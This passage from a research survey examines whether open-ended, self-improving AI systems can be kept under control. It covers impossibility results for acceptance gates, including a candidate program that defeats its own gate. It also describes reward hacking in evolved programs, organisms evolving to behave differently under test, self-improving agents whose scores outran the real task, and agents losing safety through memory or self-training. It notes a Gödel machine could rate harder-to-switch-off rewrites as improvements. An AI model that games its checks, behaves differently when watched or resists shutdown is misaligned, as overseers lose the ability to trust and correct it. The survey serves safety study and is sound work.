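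Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes little time to install, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either option. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would have to ignore some useful rewrites. A real machine also has to ignore those whose proofs it can't find with the time and memory it has. The axioms also have to describe the world well enough. For example, the machine would need axioms about wind to prove that a new controller will make a glider fly better outdoors.

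Schmidhuber isn't worried about improvements that can't be proved, because he thinks humans can't do much either when no proof exists. That seems wrong for most engineering, since people adopt a new wing because it did well in tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems also use statistical approximations instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on benchmark scores.

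Even a working Gödel machine might be hard to control. Its proofs concern only the utility function, so if that function counts flight time but not the safety of bystanders, the machine could prove that a dangerous rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber also allows for actions that extend the machine's expected life. A longer life can bring more reward, so a rewrite that made the machine harder to switch off could count as an improvement.

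### Rice's theorem

Perhaps a separate gate could check the changes that a system proposes. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, limits what such a gate can do. No computer program can take any program as input and always correctly answer a given question about what that program does, unless the answer is the same for every program.

For example, suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a control program will ever order the wings to fold. For any program A, we could write a control program that first runs A as a silent calculation and then orders the wings to fold. It would give that order only if A finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program finishes. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can do this in every case, so a perfect checker can't exist.

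Many useful checkers are still possible. One might answer correctly for most control programs and return "don't know" for the rest. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinite domains, but a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

### A candidate that depends on the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this kind of reasoning to systems that change themselves. Their model has only a few parts:

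- **Program:** the current agent is a program p, and a proposed new version is another program q.
- **True score:** J(p) measures what the designers actually care about. There may be no way to compute it.
- **Gate:** V(p,q) always finishes and gives 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".
- **Soundness:** if V(p,q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts a change that isn't an improvement.
- **Completeness:** if J(q) > J(p), then V(p,q) = 1. The gate never rejects a real improvement.

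For simplicity, the proof uses a basic true score. A program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current agent p outputs 0, so it scores 0.

Now suppose the proposed version q first runs the gate on the pair (p,q) to get the verdict on itself. It then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects q.

| Verdict on q | Output of q | True score of q | Result |
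|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement, so it isn't sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it isn't complete |

The candidate q is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so no gate can be both sound and complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that self-referring programs like q exist. Some programs use similar self-reference to print their own complete code.

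Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematics and describe this first theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. The proof also works for any other true score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as behaviours don't all score the same. A better measure of what the designers want therefore wouldn't remove the problem.

Real systems might get close to this construction by learning to predict their reviewers, for example by asking them about drafts, learning from earlier verdicts or reading their comments. But it's hard to see why anyone would want a change that is good only when rejected. A glider that flies well in the simulator and badly everywhere else is a more realistic worry, and it requires no self-reference.

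### Search, randomness and hidden gates

It is hard for a gate to judge every candidate correctly, so Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task. A searcher receives a program that generates a list of proposals, and it may read that program's code. If the list contains any improvements, the searcher only has to return one of them. Otherwise, it may return nothing.

This fails too, because the first proposal could be a program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher doesn't, while all the others are copies of the current agent. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it has picked a bad one. If it picks a copy, it has again not picked an improvement. If it returns nothing, it has missed the first proposal, which is now good.

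Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised gate always finishes and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could then go through every possible sequence of coin tosses and count the acceptances. With three tosses there are eight sequences, and if the gate accepts on six of them, its probability of accepting is 0.75. The program could accept whenever this probability is at least one half. It would then always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

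Designers could instead hide the gate's code. This makes a bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a system that receives enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate. Changing the gate over time has a similar weakness, because some candidate defeats the gate in each of its possible states. If designers can generate proposals without any feedback from the gate, the system can't use the gate's verdicts to build the bad candidate, but Moser and colleagues regard withholding all feedback as a strong restriction.

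They also say that their theorems don't apply to gates that consult a person, and they recommend occasional human judgement from outside the automated loop. This doesn't show that people would do better. An engineer with an afternoon to spend on each glider must also judge its future behaviour from limited evidence.

### What time limits restore

The impossibility no longer holds if the gate is bound by limits that it can calculate in advance. Let T be the time allowed for testing each program, B the number of proposals, and T_E the time allowed for generating each proposal. The bounded score J_T(p) is 1 if program p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise.

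The searcher now scores the current agent, then generates each of the B proposals in turn, skipping any that take too long to generate and testing the rest. It returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the current agent's. With 1,000 proposals, and up to ten seconds to generate each one and another ten to test it, the search takes at most about five and a half hours. Any proposal the searcher returns raises the bounded score, and if every proposal arrives in time and at least one raises the score, the searcher finds an improvement.

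The self-referential trick no longer works because the candidate would have to run the searcher inside itself. The searcher takes longer than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

This result covers a program that gets one input and gives one answer, whereas a real agent takes an action, sees what happens and acts again. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for such agents, but it also requires finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a limit on computing at each step, and exact, computable probabilities for how the surroundings respond. The calculation can be enormous. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, there are up to 10²⁰ possible histories, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Checking a sample would be quicker but would give only an estimate.

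### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

A gate that checks the bounded score perfectly can still accept changes that make a system worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with an example in which each program faces several tasks. The true score is the number of tasks the program eventually gets right, and the bounded score counts only those it gets right within the time limit.

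With six tasks, the chain of programs looks like this:

| Program | Right within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another. The gate records the new success but not the loss, because both tasks already counted as failures. With 2k slow tasks, k such updates raise the bounded score from 0 to k and cut the true score in half.

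This result is more worrying for designers than the self-referential candidate, because the failure requires only a run of updates that counts as steady progress by the gate's test. It can happen without an attacker or a program that reads the gate's code. But the result proves only that such a run is possible, not that it's common. In practice, a change that makes a program faster often leaves its other abilities unchanged.

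Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the usual time limit short and occasionally retesting with a longer one. In the example, a longer test would show that p₃ gets only three tasks right. People could then go back to p₀ if the archive still holds it. They say it is an open question how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapts to the schedule of longer tests. The longer test also has a time limit, so the same construction works against it with slower programs.

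### Safety without progress

A gate can be perfectly sound if it rejects every change, or complete if it accepts every change, so the theorems limit only the combination of reliability and progress. They don't show that a gate must let bad changes through, because designers can always reject a change when they are unsure. They also don't show how much progress would be lost in practice by doing this.

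A sound gate can still accept unsafe changes, because soundness only means that accepted changes raise the true score. If that score is flight distance, the gate might accept a glider that flies further but is more likely to hit someone. Designers need to include safety in the true score or check it separately.

A useful compromise is to accept a change only if it comes with a valid proof that it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. This rule is sound but will miss infinitely many real improvements. With the simple true score, proving that q is better than p includes proving that p scores 0. If p runs forever, no finite test run can show that it never outputs 1, and no fixed proof system can prove every fact of this kind. The rule may still accept infinitely many improvements, so this limit is less serious than it sounds.

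The theorems are also about the worst case over all programs, so they don't imply that self-improvement is impossible or that any particular gate is bad. A designer who restricts the kinds of programs the system can propose may be able to check all of them, but the restriction may also make the system less creative. Moser and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out which restrictions restore which guarantees.

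### Requirements on an artifact's form

Rice's theorem covers questions about what a program does. A gate can check some things about how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than 500 lines or uses only a restricted language.

The useful requirements are those that restrict a program's form in a way that also guarantees something about its behaviour. For example, designers might accept only programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. If the language has no other way to repeat steps, these programs always finish. There are still infinitely many of them, so the restriction leaves a lot of room for novelty. But it excludes some useful programs, such as a controller that must run until someone switches it off.

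Another formal requirement is an attached proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, call this proof-carrying code. They wanted a computer to run programs from strangers safely, in four steps:

1. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that programs may perform and the conditions for performing them.
2. The stranger writes a program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
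3. The receiving computer works out what has to be true for the program to obey the policy, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.
4. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program as often as it likes with no further safety checks.

This gets around Rice's theorem because the computer doesn't have to find the proof. The computer rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof, even a safe one. Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select messages from a network. The computer checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made with three other methods. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

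The user doesn't need to trust whoever sent the program. If somebody alters the program and the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. But Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the user still has to trust the proof checker and the policy.

Necula's main example shows how narrow a policy can be. It is a short program that adds up the numbers in a list, with a proof that the program reads only permitted memory and that any result it returns is a whole number. The proof doesn't establish that the sum is correct. A program that always returned zero, or one that never finished, could pass the same check.

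Proof-carrying code would suit an open-ended system because people have to understand only the policy and the checker, which can both stay the same while the artifacts change. If the system could attach a valid proof of one property to each of its million gliders, a computer could check all the proofs, and people would not face a backlog of gliders to review for that property. People would then have some control over the gliders without understanding how they work.

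### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from small programs to AI systems that act in the world. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee might be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing.

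They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because test results are a guide to later use only if the conditions are similar. They cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, although testers had examined it for months. They also think powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations, so designers should assume that conditions will change. Open-ended systems pose the same difficulty, but a proof about every glider under 500 grams would cover a strange new glider as well as a familiar one.

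The usual comparison is with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory with reducing failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers can list most of the forces that will act on a bridge, which makes bridges an easy case in one respect.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the property and the world model that somebody wrote down. Suppose the verifier proves that no glider will ever land faster than two metres per second, using a world model that includes gravity and wind. If a later glider has a poisonous coating, it will poison people even though the proof is still valid, because neither the specification nor the world model covers poison. An open-ended system makes this problem worse because it may produce kinds of novelty that nobody thought to include in the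 model.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to overestimate what might happen. They admit that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and that what people specify often differs substantially from what they intend. They suggest using several specifications, or a range of them learned from data.

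Overestimating helps with dangers that people can describe. A model that allows for gusts of up to 100 kilometres an hour from any direction covers wind patterns that nobody has recorded, but it doesn't cover poison. The objection therefore seems right, although tests have the same weakness. An outsider can at least notice from a written world model that chemistry is missing.

### When an agent changes how it learns

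A different kind of theorem concerns agents that learn from examples and also change how they learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such an agent can still learn reliably from limited data.

An agent learns by choosing a rule from a family of possible rules, such as all straight lines that might separate safe gliders from dangerous ones. Here, learning counts as reliable if, with enough examples, the agent will very probably choose a rule almost as good as the best in the family. The number of examples needed must not depend on which kinds of gliders appear.

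The key factor is how flexible the family of rules is. Researchers measure this by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family contains a rule to fit every possible set of labels. If a family can fit any labels on 1,000 gliders, an agent that perfectly fits the labels on those gliders may have learned nothing, because it could have fitted random labels equally well.

Wang and colleagues prove that learning stays reliable if and only if the set of all rules the agent could ever reach by changing itself has a finite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples can guarantee good results in every situation. The agent may still do well in some situations, and large neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts.

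One of their examples is an agent that separates two groups of points with a polynomial curve and may increase the polynomial's degree whenever this seems useful. Each increase lets it fit the existing points at least as well as before. If nothing limits the degree, the agent can end up with a family of curves so flexible that no amount of data is enough for it to learn reliably, even though every change looked sensible. They prove that this will happen if the agent's utility directly rewards extra flexibility, a strong assumption that the main theorem doesn't need.

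The words "taken together" are important because a designer who checks each version separately can miss how flexible the whole collection is. If each version of an agent contains only one rule, no single version has any flexibility. If the agent can move to any possible rule by changing itself, the whole collection can still fit anything.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a new version only if it meets two conditions. It must stay within a family of limited flexibility that the designers fixed in advance, and it must outperform the current version on separate test data by a margin of 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the real improvement the designers want.

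If ε is 0.03, τ is 0.02 and the old version has a measured error of 0.30, the new version needs a measured error of 0.22 or less. Its true error is then very probably at most 0.25, while the old version's is at least 0.27, so the change reduces the true error by at least 0.02.

This guarantee is stronger than most gates can provide, but it applies only if the examples keep coming independently from the same source and the agent can't weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues say that if the agent is allowed to change the gate, something else has to guard it, and they don't claim to have solved this problem.

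The margin also limits how long the agent can keep changing. If its true error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the permitted family has an error of 0.10, the gate can accept at most ten changes that each lower the error by 0.02. After that it will reject everything. For the agent to keep changing, the designers would have to relax the gate or give the agent new tasks, and the guarantee for the old tasks doesn't carry over to new ones.

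## Experiments on what open-ended systems produce when left to run

Proofs can show what might happen in the worst case, but researchers have to run a system to learn what usually happens. They have done this for decades with simulated evolution and, more recently, with AI agents that modify themselves. Most of these systems are only partly open-ended because, although they build new artifacts from old ones, they usually optimize a score that somebody fixed in advance.

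### Evolving programs that passed the wrong test

In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures, changes the copies at random and keeps some of them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers in this field for stories about results that had surprised them, and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Because of this selection, we can't use the collection to estimate how often such surprises occur, but it's a good guide to how they happen.

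Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Many learned to jump, but others grew into tall towers and scored well without moving. To prevent this, Krcah changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better, but when he watched them, he saw that they still weren't jumping. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

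A second case is GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software and favours candidates that pass more tests. When researchers applied it to a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. This passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order. In a different experiment, candidates earned points by matching correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring procedure then gave every candidate perfect marks.

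Krcah and the GenProg researchers each gave their systems an explicit goal, so these cases are closer to ordinary directed search. Charles Ofria's experiment was more open-ended because his digital organisms competed only to copy themselves. He wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to block any mutation that made them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

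This worked for a while, but then copying rates began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line during the run and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

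The previous section described a candidate program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate predicts. Ofria's organisms came to behave differently under test without any such deliberate design and without access to the gate's code. For this behavior to evolve, it was enough that the test differed from the main environment and that organisms behaving well only under test left more offspring.

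In all three cases, people found the problem by looking at something besides the score, such as the creatures' movements, the repaired code or the copying rate outside the test. The collection could only include exploits that someone noticed, so these cases don't show that people generally notice when a gate fails.

### Would a second run turn out the same way?

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life, and argued that human-level intelligence probably wouldn't arise again. Whether repeated runs give similar results also matters to anyone supervising an open-ended system. If every run of the glider program ends with similar gliders, engineers can learn most of what to expect by first running it in a sealed simulator, but if the runs differ widely, a harmless first run is little evidence that the second will be harmless.

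Researchers can rerun evolution to a limited extent with bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and his laboratory has frozen samples of them ever since. All twelve came to grow faster, so that change was predictable, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 30,000 generations. When the laboratory restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only rarely. It did so more often from later samples than from early ones, so something in the population's history had apparently made the change easier.

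Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar experiment for open-ended AI. Researchers would run a system for a fixed time, then split it into several copies that continue independently with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. Ecoffet and colleagues cite earlier studies of chance and history in digital evolution, by Taylor and Hallam in 1998 and by Wagenaar and Adami in 2004, but note that these didn't consider safety or recent kinds of open-ended search.

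Splitting a run would also help engineers test whether the odd glider in round 50 led to a dangerous design much later. Deleting the glider and rerunning the program once can't show this, but engineers could start 50 copies from round 50 with the glider and 50 without it. If a dangerous design appears in 20 of the first group and 4 of the second, the glider probably mattered. This method takes a hundred runs, but the engineers wouldn't need to follow any particular chain of descent.

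*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison using a language model. Its system evolves programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the language model repeatedly rewrites existing warriors, and the system keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type. The round's champion joins a list of past champions, and in the next round the system searches for a warrior that can beat all of them. The set of opponents therefore changes every round, while the scoring rule stays the same.

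The researchers ran the system 96 times, starting from a different human-written warrior each time. They measured a warrior's behaviour by how well it did against each of 317 human-written opponents. They also converted the text of its code into a list of numbers to represent it, with similar texts getting similar lists.

Over the rounds, the warriors beat or drew with a growing share of the human-written opponents. Warriors from different runs also became more similar in behaviour, but not in code. If other systems work this way, what engineers learn about behaviour in one run may apply to the next, but they would have to study each new run's code from scratch.

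This is limited evidence of predictability. The tendency to converge appears only when the researchers combine many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs used the same language model and scoring rule, which may explain some of the similarity. The runs also began with different warriors, so they test whether different starting points lead to similar results, whereas the experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed would test how far runs diverge from a shared starting point.

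Within each run, the warriors' behaviour changed less and less as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of ten in the tenth. The system may have become more predictable because it was producing less that was new. If so, we can learn little from the result about systems that keep producing new behaviour.

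Evolving warriors against changing opponents did help them succeed more widely. When the researchers evolved each warrior against a single fixed opponent, the 294 resulting warriors could together beat or draw with 96 per cent of the human-written ones, but a typical warrior managed only 28 per cent because it had adapted to one opponent. This supports the claim that open-ended methods can make their products more robust, at least within one game.

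Kumar and colleagues also examined whether they could predict a warrior's strength without running it. A simple statistical model that used only the code explained about 46 per cent of the variation in strength. That is quite good for a game in which a tiny code change can reverse a battle's result, but more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The comments in the code are a poor substitute for running the warrior, because the language model wrote them and they may be wrong.

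### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Gödel machine needs a proof before each change to itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Since an agent is itself software, it can also edit its own code. The system runs the archive loop that *Hyperagents* later extended:

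1. The archive begins with one simple agent. It has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent, favouring high scorers with few working offspring but giving every agent in the archive some chance.
3. The parent examines the logs of its own past tests, proposes a new feature and writes that feature into a copy of its code.
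4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and the very best agents may go on to 140 more.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agents couldn't change the language model, the tasks or the rules for running the archive, and *Hyperagents* had similar limits. These limits leave much less room for novelty than the word "self-improving" suggests.

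The researchers ran the loop for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python software projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Newer language models have since overtaken the ones behind these 2025 results, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the final scores.

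The Polyglot result also shows that scores on a test used to select artifacts can overstate how good those artifacts are. On the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, a gain of 24 points. On the full set of tasks, the gain was 16.5 points, about two thirds as much. Luck is one likely reason. An agent that can solve 30 per cent of all the tasks has roughly a one in seven chance of solving at least 38 per cent of a random 50. When a system tests dozens of agents and picks the one with the highest score, that score will often be partly due to luck.

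Still, most of the improvement seems to be real. When the researchers switched the best SWE-bench agent to a different language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the first agent solved 19 per cent with that model. The best agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never encountered while evolving. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, reaching 24.5 per cent.

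The researchers then tested two versions of the system with parts removed, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so improvements to later agents didn't help produce further agents, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made every later improvement harder.

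The archive helped because weaker agents sometimes led to better ones. Two modifications in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, but the system later built better agents on top of them. The statistical gate from the previous section, which accepts only clear improvements, would have rejected both. This is experimental evidence for the tension between control and creativity that Ecoffet and colleagues described. Designers can partly avoid this tension by using two gates. They could use a loose gate to choose which agents stay in a sealed archive for further experiments, and a strict one to choose which agents anybody uses.

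The agents' changes to themselves were easy enough to understand. Early agents could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view particular lines and replace parts of the text. Some agents began to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced 80 agents, or roughly six a day, which a small team could probably review. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people could keep up with a system that ran for years or produced thousands of agents a day.

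Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits, monitored the changes and recorded each agent's ancestry. They found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warn that selecting agents for their coding scores, as the system did, could introduce vulnerabilities or amplify misalignment over many generations. In a preliminary attempt to use the system to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, an agent improved its score without solving the problem the score was meant to represent, as GenProg had done with its empty list.

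### Measuring safety before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly. They use "misevolution" to mean an agent's self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. They examined four parts of an agent that can change, which they call pathways.

| Pathway | What changes | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights of the language model | Models that train on tasks they generate, and an agent that plans its own training in computer use | Safety scores fell for every model trained on self-generated tasks, and in most risk categories for the computer-use agent |
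| Memory | Stored lessons and past experiences | A coding agent, and seven language models with records of past cases | The coding agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent |
| Tool | Programs the agent writes or downloads for later use | Agents built on leading language models | They made and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76 per cent of cases, and failed to reject malicious downloads nearly 93 per cent of the time |
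| Workflow | The arrangement of steps by which agents do a task | A system that searches for better arrangements | Safety also got worse |

The figures for tools show how often something happens, not how much that rate has changed, as the other figures do. An agent that accepts a malicious download 93 per cent of the time may have done so just as often before it began to improve itself. That rate is still a problem for an agent that collects its own tools, because it can build on whatever it downloads.

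On the model pathway, one of the systems alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. Shao and colleagues trained two models this way for 200 steps, without giving them harmful examples, and tested them every 10 steps. The models' safety declined gradually. After its own training, the computer-use agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

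These results show that self-training can make a model less safe, but they don't show that it is worse than training on tasks that people chose, because they only compare the same model before and after self-training. Several of the models were base models, which developers haven't trained to follow instructions and which usually have had little safety training. The results for models with such training are more relevant to the agents that people use.

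The memory experiment is more striking because the underlying model didn't change. The coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down general strategies from its experience. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, along with those strategies. Its refusal rate was 54.4 per cent, down from 99.4 per cent without the strategies, and its rate of successful compliance rose from 0.6 per cent to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it seems to have neither refused nor produced anything that worked.

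Giving the agent strategies for fixing software weakened its resistance to harmful requests. This fits the argument by Chen and colleagues that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it. But the researchers compared an agent that had the strategies with one that didn't, so the cause could be the content of the strategies or just the extra text. A useful further test would give an agent the same amount of irrelevant text.

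This kind of damage is easy to undo. The agent's weights didn't change, so deleting the strategies would restore the agent that had refused 99.4 per cent of the requests. Developers can reverse the damage from self-training only if they have kept a copy of the old weights.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents learn bad habits from past success. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but now harmed the user or someone else with a stake in the result. In one medical case, the model reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5 did best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also among the most capable models, did worst.

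The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the cases show that one-sided experience can mislead a model, but not that agents would collect such experience on their own. Shao and colleagues therefore also simulated whole conversations between agents and users, and observed similar results. They discuss possible remedies but call them preliminary.

These experiments show that some real systems drift away from safe behaviour, even over short periods and without an attacker. The argument from novelty had not settled this, and the experiments don't show that novelty is the cause. The coding agent, for example, drifted after only three rounds of routine work.

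Most of the scores also measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests, which is different from whether people can control it. An agent that obeys every instruction is dangerous when misused but very easy to control. To find out whether people are losing control of an agent, researchers would need to test whether people can still stop it and undo its changes after it has modified itself many times.

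### What the artifacts look like inside

All of these experiments judge artifacts by what they do. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the internal structure of artifacts that do the same thing. Some of these artifacts came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time, picked the ones they liked, and received a new set of offspring. They didn't need a goal, so a visitor whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots.

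A small neural network draws each picture. It takes the position of a point and returns a colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Researchers can also display the activity of each artificial neuron at every point, which lets them see how the network builds the picture. They can't do this for a language model, because it has too many possible inputs to display its response to each one.

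Kumar and colleagues' main comparison is between two networks that draw practically the same skull. For the first, they rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computes. For the second, they kept the layout, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained the network by gradient descent, the standard method of making many small adjustments that reduce the error.

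The two networks differed greatly in their internal structure. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides became symmetrical in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was a disorganised patchwork that became symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

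So two artifacts can behave identically even though one is much easier to understand and modify. An acceptance gate that examines only the output would rate them equally. The open-ended process also produced the more orderly network here, which goes against the expectation that open-ended search must produce artifacts that are harder to understand.

This may not generalise. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures in depth, in what they call a toy domain, and they don't know exactly why the Picbreeder networks are so orderly. Picbreeder's algorithm starts with very small networks and gradually adds to them, which probably helps. Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder pictures without people guiding the search, and got networks that were larger than the originals. This suggests that the absence of a fixed goal matters too.

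Human selection may be the most important factor. Kumar and colleagues note that humans like symmetry and other regular patterns, and Picbreeder's visitors chose the parents at every step. A system that picks parents automatically would lack this influence, and nobody could look over fifteen candidates at every step of a process that makes a million artifacts. The study therefore provides evidence about open-ended search with constant human selection, but little evidence about a self-modifying agent that works alone.

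Two follow-up studies look at whether this order is useful and whether designers can get it another way. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested what happens when people change part of what a network does. One example is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built a network by hand that stores the slope once and uses it for both sides. Training this network on the right side alone until the slope there is 1.2 can change the left side to match. An ordinary trained network has no such link, so training on the right may spoil the left.

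Lehman and Stanley trained networks on only one side of a function, alternating between two versions of it, then measured the damage to the other side. The orderly networks suffered substantially less damage, both with simple functions and with Picbreeder pictures. This is desirable for control because people who correct one fault don't want to cause another somewhere they aren't looking. But the advantage held only when the change fitted the network's existing structure. Too large a change in slope could break the symmetry, even though the new target was still symmetrical.

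Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get orderly networks without open-ended search. They trained a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. Regular patterns compress well, so this encourages order. On a Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced an internal structure that reflected the butterfly's symmetry better than ordinary training did. In a separate experiment on a form of arithmetic, a network trained this way needed only about a twelfth as much training before it could solve problems outside its training set.

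If the method also works in large models, designers could build a preference for orderly structure into training instead of depending on people to breed that structure. Orderly structure would then be fully a design-stage requirement. So far the evidence comes from small networks, and Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three papers, so the two later studies don't independently confirm the first.

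## Studies of whether people can follow what AI systems produce

An orderly network should be easier to understand, but only a test on people can show whether they do understand it. Such a test might measure whether people can learn from an artifact, tell if it is right, or keep up as more artifacts arrive. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A chess student can learn a lot from a grandmaster's game without being able to spot its mistakes, and an engineer who catches every fault in a glider may take a day to check each one and fall behind as more arrive.

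Researchers have studied all three abilities, but mostly with systems that are open-ended only in part or not at all.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether top chess players could learn ideas that a machine had found without human help. The machine was AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers extracted ideas from it in four steps:

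1. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each feature of the network's internal activity. For each concept, a computer looked for the v with the smallest total size, written ‖v‖₁, that still accounted for a plan AlphaZero had chosen. Keeping the total small removes irrelevant features.
2. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games.
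3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI agent that didn't know it, and dropped those that didn't help the agent.
4. They found chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles. The solution to a puzzle was the move AlphaZero chose.

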